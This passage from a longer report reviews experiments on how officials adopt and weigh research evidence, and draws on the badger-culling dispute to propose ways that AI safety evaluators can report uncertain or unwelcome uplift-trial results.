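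About 32% of towns in the uninvited group sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, with an interval from roughly zero to 21. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so every 100 invitations led about four more towns to send reminders. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

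This is good evidence that a research finding can change what a government does, even without a crisis or a campaign. But the researchers chose a policy that was cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and that brought in money. They acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

### Seventy-three trials in American cities

The mayors heard about one successful policy, so that experiment cannot show whether officials use strong results more often than weak ones. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) could test this because they had a complete set of trials, including the failures. Between 2015 and 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, a UK-based group that applies behavioural science to public services, ran 73 randomised trials with 30 American cities. In each, a city department tested new wording or a new message, such as a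 simpler letter about an unpaid traffic fine. On average the messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

From March 2021 the researchers spent a year asking every department what messages it had sent since its trial. The cities had used the tested message in 20 of 73 cases. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

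| Type of trial | Trials | Message used afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Significant improvement | 33 | 10 (30%) |
| Improvement, but not significant | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| No improvement | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Changed a message the city already sent | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| Introduced a new message | 52 | 6 (12%) |

Statistical significance made almost no difference to whether cities used a message. The size of the effect may have mattered a little, since cities used 17% of the messages in the bottom third for effect size and 38% of those in the top third, but chance could explain that gap. With only 73 trials, this is weak evidence that the strength of a result does not matter at all. The rate of use for the 33 significant results could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 26 points higher than for the other 40.

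The difference between existing and new messages is much too large to be due to chance. It also held when the researchers compared trials within the same city and allowed for the type of message and the seniority of the staff involved. Two new messages each raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points, but neither city kept using its message.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. To send a message, a city has to decide to send something, which takes staff time and a manager's approval, and then choose the words. If a letter already goes out every year, the city only has to choose the words. For a new message, the decision to send it had been made as part of the trial, and nobody made that decision again when the trial ended. Whenever a city dropped a new message, it sent nothing in its place. Staff had not forgotten the results, since 14 of the 15 who mentioned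 them years later remembered them correctly.

Evidence did seem to matter once a routine existed. Among the 21 existing messages, cities used nine of the ten that had produced a significant improvement and five of the eleven that had not. The sample is small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in sixteen.

Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics or staff of similar units, to predict the results. They guessed the overall rate of use fairly well, at 32%. But they expected it to be 11 points higher where a message already existed, and it was 55 points higher. The researchers then asked staff in cities that had dropped a successful message, and 45 officials elsewhere, what would help most. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first and stronger evidence near the bottom.

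These cities were probably better than average at using research, since they had volunteered for trials and helped to design them, but they got only a third of the improvement they would have had from using every message that worked. Adoption rates vary widely in the other studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list. None of ten sites of an American car-rental firm adopted a plan to vary prices with the age of the car, and 14% of 132 football makers in Pakistan adopted a more efficient technique. Of 41 projects that the American aid agency USAID backed, 24% went on to reach more than a million people. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread, though they may also have been cheaper. In China, 54% of 633 policies that officials tested regionally became national. But the officials chose where to run the trials and worked harder in those places,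 so the trials probably overstated how well the policies worked. The later badger culls had a similar weakness, because farmers chose the locations.

Existing routines may also have mattered in Brazil. In DellaVigna and colleagues' reanalysis, mayors whose towns already sent letters were more than ten times as likely to adopt the full recommended wording as mayors whose towns sent none. The estimate is rough, and a different model fits the data about as well.

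### How much weight a result gets

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether trial results change officials' beliefs. They asked 764 Brazilian officials, about half of them mayors, how much early-childhood programmes improve children's test scores. They then offered each official the result of a real trial, chosen at random from four, and asked again.

If a person's old estimate is *a* and the study's result is *s*, the new estimate can be written as

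(1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *s*,

where *w* is the weight on the study. On average *w* was about one third. An official who had expected a gain of 12 points and saw a study that found 6 would move to 10. This average hides a lot of variation, and 28% of the officials did not move at all.

Readers should give more weight to larger studies. Under standard assumptions, the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) should grow in proportion to the sample size. A Colombian trial in the experiment was 10.9 times the size of a Jamaican one, but its ratio was only 1.8 times as high. The ratio for a large American trial should have been 37.9 times that for a small one in Michigan, but it was only 5.4 times as high. The officials knew that larger studies are better, but adjusted much too little. The researchers cannot tell whether the officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little.

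Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found the same weakness with confidence intervals. They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and then assigned the probabilities again.

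Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of them, although they knew less about the studies. None of the groups responded much to the width of the confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical respondent would put the effect at 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, a modest error. The respondent would also be considerably overconfident, with a range of plausible values 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2.

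The same people were more cautious when they allocated money. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's allocation. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less, and gave research 5.7 points more. They may have been responding sensibly to uncertainty or putting off a decision.

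Vivalt and Coville found that people gave more weight to results that were better than expected, by up to 0.17 on the scale of *w*, though the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only answers with weights between 0 and 1. Hjort and colleagues found no such difference, but their interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.15, so a moderate bias towards good news would fit both sets of data.

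Hjort and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias, the habit of trusting evidence more when it supports what one already thinks. They found none, and if anything the officials gave slightly less weight to evidence that supported their existing views. This is encouraging, but the evidence concerned the size of the gain from preschool, which few people tie to their political identity.

### When the numbers are unwelcome

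In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, the Danish researchers Dahlmann and Petersen discuss the results of experiments they and colleagues ran on Danish city councillors. The team chose a subject on which politicians do take sides, whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services. They emailed all 2,445 of the country's councillors in 2014, and 954 took part.

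Each councillor saw an invented table showing how many users were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two suppliers, and had to say which supplier had done better. In one version the suppliers were schools, and 84% of parents were satisfied with one and 75% with the other. The table gave numbers of parents rather than percentages, so the councillors had to do some arithmetic to find the one right answer. When the suppliers were called A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics.

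When the table labelled the suppliers public and private, councillors' answers depended heavily on their political views. Between 84% and 98% of those whose views best matched the numbers answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views conflicted most with them. Random guessing would have been right half the time. Ordinary citizens who took the same test showed a similar but somewhat weaker pattern.

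In a third experiment the team tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre using figures for one, three or five kinds of injury, all pointing the same way. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most pleased by the result and those most displeased grew with more evidence, from 28 percentage points to 50. About two thirds of the growth came from the pleased group, whose share of correct answers rose from 77% to 92%. The displeased group did slightly worse, but that could be chance. The gap also grew when the public centre did better, but that could be chance too. Citizens showed no clear effect.

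The headline of Dahlmann and Petersen's article also says that politicians given more evidence "double down", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. More evidence did not help the people who disliked it, but it did not clearly make their answers worse. Dahlmann and Petersen expect unambiguous evidence to win politicians over if it keeps coming for long enough, as they think it has on global warming, but an experiment that takes a few minutes cannot test this. The councillors also knew that the figures were invented, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and some may have used the question to express an opinion.

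### What changes in a national dispute

Parts of the badger story seem consistent with these studies. The strength of the evidence was a poor guide to what ministers did. In 2003 they halted reactive culling on the basis of a borderline estimate. In 2008 they refused to cull although the benefit inside the culled areas was well established, and in 2020 they announced the end of culling while citing evidence that it worked. The story also fits the American officials' emphasis on priority from the top, because the 2010 coalition promised badger control before it consulted anyone.

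Inertia explains less, because ministers stopped a practice more than twenty years old in 1997 and built up a new one from 2013 that was expensive and unpopular. But culling spread quickly once a licensing system existed, and the routine may have helped.

The larger differences between the reminder letter trials and the badger trial are political. Reminder letters have no organised opposition. In the American trials, lawyers and communications staff had approved each message before anyone tested it, so a good result met little resistance. DellaVigna and colleagues warn that political barriers may be higher elsewhere. The badger trial began without that agreement, and its results would hurt either farmers or the people who wanted to protect badgers, both of whom had campaigners and lawyers.

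A Brazilian mayor could also adopt the letter more or less alone, after hearing about it from a trusted organisation. Ministers heard about the badger trial from scientists who disagreed with each other and from farming and wildlife groups that wanted particular answers. The Danish result is therefore probably a better guide to the badger case than the Brazilian one, and partisans could interpret the badger data much more freely than a table with one right answer. This may be part of the reason the two sides still disagreed after twenty more years of data, although much of the new evidence was ambiguous.

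None of these experiments measured what politicians say in public. George Eustice may have understood in 2018 why his scientists had warned against drawing conclusions from the culling figures, but a private test of his beliefs would not have shown whether he would repeat the warning to Parliament. A politician who cites a result selectively may have misread it, or may have understood it and left part of it out. Better explanations from scientists would help only with misreading.

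There is little research on how officials respond to evidence about AI. Of the ten earlier studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list, one concerns AI. In that study, researchers trained 301 Pakistani deputy ministers in the technology and measured their support for using it in policy. None of the ten studies tested how officials respond to a safety evaluation of an AI model.

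## How evaluators can present uncertain or unwelcome results

Evaluators can do little to stop a politician who understands a result from leaving part of it out, but they can make honest misreadings less likely and omissions easier to spot. This usually means admitting uncertainty, which many scientists and officials avoid because they expect to lose the public's trust if they do.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

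*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that fear in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain (1,484,000). Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence explaining that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average trust on a seven-point scale.

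| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence clearly reduced trust, but the range had very little effect. Across the four online experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the figure and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. One of these experiments used a net migration figure, and people responded to the range in the same way whether they liked or disliked immigration. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range made no difference to their trust.

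Later studies mostly agree. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding a range of 10% to 34% to a hospitalisation rate of 17% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. So Defra probably gained no trust by giving 27% without a range in its 2003 press release.

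People's reactions vary around these averages. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of people in some earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Most of the studies that Dries and colleagues pooled used fictitious settings with no real communicator. In a real dispute, opponents can quote whichever end of the range suits them.

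Readers also learn less from a range than statisticians hope. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. Vivalt and Coville similarly found that policymakers largely ignored the width of confidence intervals. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports randomised trials in which margins of error helped only a minority to interpret the statistics, and made people think the evidence as a whole was weaker than it was. People judged the certainty of the evidence better when it was stated in plain words, though most still misjudged it. Evaluators should therefore give the range and explain what it includes, for example that the true effect could be zero.

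Overconfidence can also reduce trust, but later, when better evidence contradicts the claim. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. One version gave its effectiveness as 60%. The other gave it as between 50% and 70% and admitted that the data allowed nothing more precise. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. Then everyone read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, and trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had heard the confident version.

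The two announcements differed in several other ways, so the range alone may not explain the gap. But the experiment may help explain why Rooker was disappointed in 2007 with the badger trial, which Krebs and colleagues had oversold. Promising less, however, might have made the trial harder to fund.

### Agreeing beforehand what each result would mean

The Royal Statistical Society's advice to plan for every outcome is easy to accept but vague. For an uplift trial, the plan could be a small table. Evaluators and officials might agree, for example, that a model matters for policy if it enables at least 5 more beginners in every 100 to complete a dangerous task. Before the trial starts, they would use the table to record what each possible 95% interval would lead to.

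| Interval for extra successes per 100 beginners | What it would mean | What officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end above 5 | The model helps enough to matter | Ask the developer for stronger safeguards |
| Interval includes 5 | The trial cannot tell | Keep the present safeguards and fund a larger trial |
| Upper end between 0 and 5 | Any help is too small to matter | Change nothing and test the next model |
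| Upper end below 0 | Beginners do worse with the model | Find out whether the model gave bad advice that a newer one would not |

Filling in the table can show officials that a trial is badly designed before they pay for it. Suppose 8% of beginners succeed without AI and each group has 200 people. If the model made no difference, the interval would extend about 5.3 points on either side of the estimate, and more than half of such trials would end in the "cannot tell" row. With 800 people in each group, the interval would extend only 2.7 points on either side.

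Agreeing to a written plan limits what officials can do later, and some will refuse. The plan also binds nobody unless it has legal force. The figure of 5 in 100 is a judgement about acceptable risk, so evaluators cannot set it alone, and negotiating it might take longer than building the test. Even so, if a minister ignores a written plan, journalists and MPs can ask why.

### Preparing officials without showing them the data

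The badger trial's statisticians had good reasons to keep the figures secret, but the secrecy caused resentment. As Woodroffe, who took part in the trial, puts it, "if you're unaccustomed to experimental design, blinding looks a lot like secrecy". She believes the resentment lasted, and that Defra staff still unhappy about the 2003 result briefed King before he dismissed the finding of harm on neighbouring land. This is only her account, and King would probably dispute it.

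Woodroffe asks whether a senior official should have seen the interim results, so that Defra could prepare. She doubts that the official could have kept the figures from ministers, or that the trial would have survived if they had become known. The official would also have had to advise ministers on tuberculosis while concealing the most relevant fact.

Officials could practise explaining unwelcome results while the real data stay hidden. Evaluators could invent several sets of results, including one in which the policy does harm, and ask officials to draft the advice to ministers and the press release for each. This takes up senior people's time, and a leaked draft about an imaginary harm could cause alarm. Evaluators could also ask officials to record their forecasts, as researchers did with experts before Active Site's laboratory trial. Righetti, who helped to run that trial, found the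 forecasts very useful as a reference point. Officials who have written down a forecast cannot easily claim afterwards that they knew the answer all along.

Private briefings need a written record. Bourne told MPs in July 2007 that his group had never changed its opinion on culling, or the tone of its advice to ministers, since the relevant data became available (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee). But ministers and farmers' leaders said the final report had surprised them. A short note agreed by both sides after each meeting would have shown who was right.

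### One sentence, with counts and a date

George Eustice could quote the 2018 culling figures without the scientists' warning because the warning was in the introduction and the figures were in tables elsewhere. An evaluator can make this harder by stating the effect as a range, in the same sentence as its conditions. The badger trial's result could have read: "Repeated trapping by ministry staff prevented between 12% and 33% of breakdowns inside the culled areas, and probably caused more on the land around them." Someone who quoted only the first half would still include the range and the method.

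Sentences that put the range first are clumsy, and editors will write their own headlines. A range without a best estimate may also suggest that every value in it is equally likely, so the best estimate should follow. Evaluators may be tempted to narrow the range, because the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that people may respond better to advice given as a narrow range than as a wide one. The interval that Defra published in 2003 was too narrow, though nobody has suggested that this was deliberate.

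For AI models, the most important condition to report is whether the safeguards were on. If a company reports only tests with safeguards on, its model will look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, so the results could make the model look more dangerous than it is with them on.

Evaluators should report results as both percentages and counts, and state the starting rate they assumed. In its 2011 policy, Defra presented its forecast of a 16% reduction as 47 of 292 breakdowns prevented. The count depends on how common the disease is, so in a district with half as many breakdowns, the same 16% reduction would prevent about 23.

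AI results also need an expiry date. Righetti calls the Active Site result a "mid-2025 snapshot". News outlets were still repeating METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down after METR had newer data pointing the other way. A fixed date is simple but arbitrary, and anyone who dislikes a result can dismiss it the day after it expires. Evaluators would do better to add a condition, such as the release of a model that scores clearly higher on a named test. The badger trial's results applied only to culling done in the same way, so the condition would have been a change of method, which happened when farmers started shooting.

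### Whether evaluators should recommend a policy

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, distinguishes several roles that experts can play. An issue advocate argues for one option, while an honest broker sets out the available options and their consequences so that someone else can choose. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which experts hide a preference behind a show of neutral science. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, adds that Pielke thinks scientists must choose between advocacy and brokerage when uncertainty is high and values are in dispute, and that brokers are more often organisations than individuals.

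The badger dispute met both conditions. The Royal Statistical Society, in a case study prepared with Christl Donnelly, describes the trial's statisticians as "honest brokers of the evidence" who did not advocate a particular outcome. That description fits the way they explained the 2003 result to ministers, but it fits 2007 less well, when Donnelly and her colleagues advised against culling altogether. By Pielke's definition, that advice was issue advocacy because it narrowed the choice, but it was not stealth advocacy because the group gave it openly and published its reasons. However, Bourne's overview combined the trial data, the economics and a forecast about farmers in a single conclusion, and a hurried reader could have taken all of it for a finding.

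In December 2007 King objected to this, complaining that the group had dismissed its own evidence of a benefit "not for scientific reasons" but because of opinions about cost and practicality that nobody had peer reviewed (King). If a recommendation goes beyond the data, people who dislike it can use that to discredit the data as well. Recommendations also involve value judgments on which scientists have no special authority, such as how many badgers it is acceptable to kill to prevent one breakdown. AISI has a further reason for caution about making recommendations, because it risks losing developers' cooperation.

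The first answer from the Independent Scientific Group on Cattle TB was about its remit. Its terms of reference, in Hansard (1998), began with the task of advising ministers "on implementation of the Krebs Report". This wording does not settle the argument, because Bourne could rely on "advising" and Rooker on "implementation". The second answer, that practicality was part of the science, was better. In its reply to King, the group argued that practical difficulties made harm "a more likely outcome than the intended benefits".

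If evaluators don't assess a policy's economics and practicality, nobody else may do so. King's brief excluded both. Had the group left them out too, ministers would have had two reports on whether an ideal cull works, and neither would have covered whether anyone could carry one out.

*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) advises experts to inform rather than persuade, to offer balance but not false balance, to disclose uncertainty, to state the quality of the evidence and to warn readers about misinformation. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tested the five rules together by rewriting a persuasive government text on building a nuclear power station to follow them, then randomly assigning 1,034 people to read one version or the other. Readers rated the balanced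 text 4.92 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 4.70. The gain came from readers who were neutral or hostile to nuclear power. A similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines found no average difference in trust, but sceptics again trusted the balanced text more.

The persuasive text on nuclear power won more support for the power station than the balanced text did, even though readers trusted it less. An evaluator who wants a particular policy will therefore win less support for it by being balanced. Evaluators should usually be balanced anyway, because people who already distrust the source of an unwelcome result are the most likely to reject it.

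Evaluators can still make recommendations. A report can label separately what the study found, what the evaluators forecast about putting a policy into practice, and what they would do. The evidence for each forecast should be next to it, and outside experts should review the forecasts as they review the data. Labels also make it easier to quote one part without the others, as Miliband seems to have done when he told colleagues that large culls could work. The sentence that reports the finding should therefore include any forecast of something that could reverse the effect, such as a poorly run cull.

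### Publishing the data and agreeing with critics

The badger trial's scientists published the breakdown counts for each area, so others could reanalyse them almost twenty years later. Torgerson and colleagues found the mistakes in Mills and colleagues' Bayesian models because the code was public. Nobody outside the American government can check its tests of AI models in this way. But open data also lets a critic run many analyses and publish the one that suits them. An analysis plan fixed before the study helps, because readers can see which result the evaluators had committed to reporting.

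Publishing the details of an AI test may also help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a developer leave such details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. This keeps the details secret while still allowing an outside check, provided the body has the time and independence to do one.

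*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting a lack of consensus slightly lowered it. Both effects were about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the experiments in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a dissenting source substantially changed what participants believed, but they took little notice of signs that a source had conflicting interests.

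Evaluators have good reason to write a joint statement with their critics, as King and the trial's scientists came close to doing in December 2007. Their version came too late, two months after they had quarrelled in front of MPs, and King alone wrote the letter, including the account of where Bourne was wrong. A better statement would carry both sides' signatures, appear with the results or soon after, and list the remaining disagreements in words that each side accepts. But writing one would delay publication, perhaps until an AI result is out of date, and people negotiating a text tend to settle on vague wording.

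### Reporting standards for AI tests

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, turns several of these practices into a checklist for AI companies. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups to write its 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report should include the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the uncertainty of the scores and how human experts did on the same test. Companies should also set out in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and describe any notable disagreement over how to interpret the results.

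Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. For example, no company had specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong. No single report came close to meeting 16 criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

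These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which models picked one right answer from a list. When the test's makers required models to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others.

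The comparison covers reporting from before the STREAM standard existed, so it doesn't show how companies have responded to the standard. All three people who wrote the comparison had also helped write STREAM, though they sent their findings to the companies for comment. They chose companies that already published a lot, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that the STREAM checklist covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could satisfy every item with a poor test. It also gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, the kind of test closest to the badger trial. There are now several competing formats. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short standard summary for all kinds of AI test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that its creators have already applied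 to 101,843 results from 5,816 models, finding systematic gaps in reporting. It criticises earlier proposals for not being put into practice. Automated checks can show that a report omits something, but someone still has to persuade the company to supply the missing information.

### Two summaries of one trial

Imagine a trial in spring 2026 that gives 200 beginners an AI model and the internet, and another 200 only the internet. The task is a harmless stand-in for weapons work, with four steps. The model's safety filters are off. With AI, 24 people finish the task, and without it 16 do. At the first step the group with AI is also ahead, by 130 people to 108, which is statistically significant. There is no significant difference at the other steps. Here is a poor summary in 100 words:

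> A landmark trial found no evidence that AI gives beginners significant help with dangerous laboratory work. Participants using AI were 50% more likely to succeed, but this difference was not statistically significant and is somewhat uncertain. AI did significantly improve results at the first stage. The trial, the most rigorous of its kind, used a leading AI model in a realistic laboratory. Its findings are reassuring and show that existing safeguards are working. New restrictions on developers would therefore be premature, although governments should keep monitoring the risks as the technology develops.

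A company could quote the summary's first sentence, and a campaigner could quote its second. The summary admits uncertainty in the vague form that reduces trust most, and it gives no counts, dates or model name. It presents the result for the first step as solid, although with four comparisons there is almost a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm even if AI has no effect. The claim about safeguards is wrong because they were off. The summary also presents its policy advice as if it followed from the data.

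A better summary of the same length uses the rule agreed before the trial, that 5 extra successes in 100 would matter:

> **Finding:** With AI, an estimated 2 fewer to 10 more beginners in every 100 would finish a harmless stand-in for weapons work than with only the internet. The best estimate is 4 more, as 24 of 200 finished with AI and 16 of 200 with only the internet. The trial took place in a stocked laboratory in spring 2026 and included no experts. The AI group used Model X with its safety filters off. **Judgement:** A very large effect is unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out one that matters. **Agreed response:** Officials will keep present safeguards and fund a larger trial. **Expiry:** March 2027, or when the developer releases a stronger model.

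This version has drawbacks too. It leaves out the first step, so the full report must include that result or critics will suspect it was hidden. It is also dull and may not change many minds. *Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies*, an overview of research on communicating with health officials, found that officials thought evidence summaries were easy to understand, but that the summaries had little effect on their knowledge or decisions. That finding comes from only two studies. Messages tailored to a particular audience seemed to do better.

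A reporter could still work out from the better summary that people with AI were "50% more likely" to finish, but anyone who checked the summary would see that the figure came from a difference of eight people.
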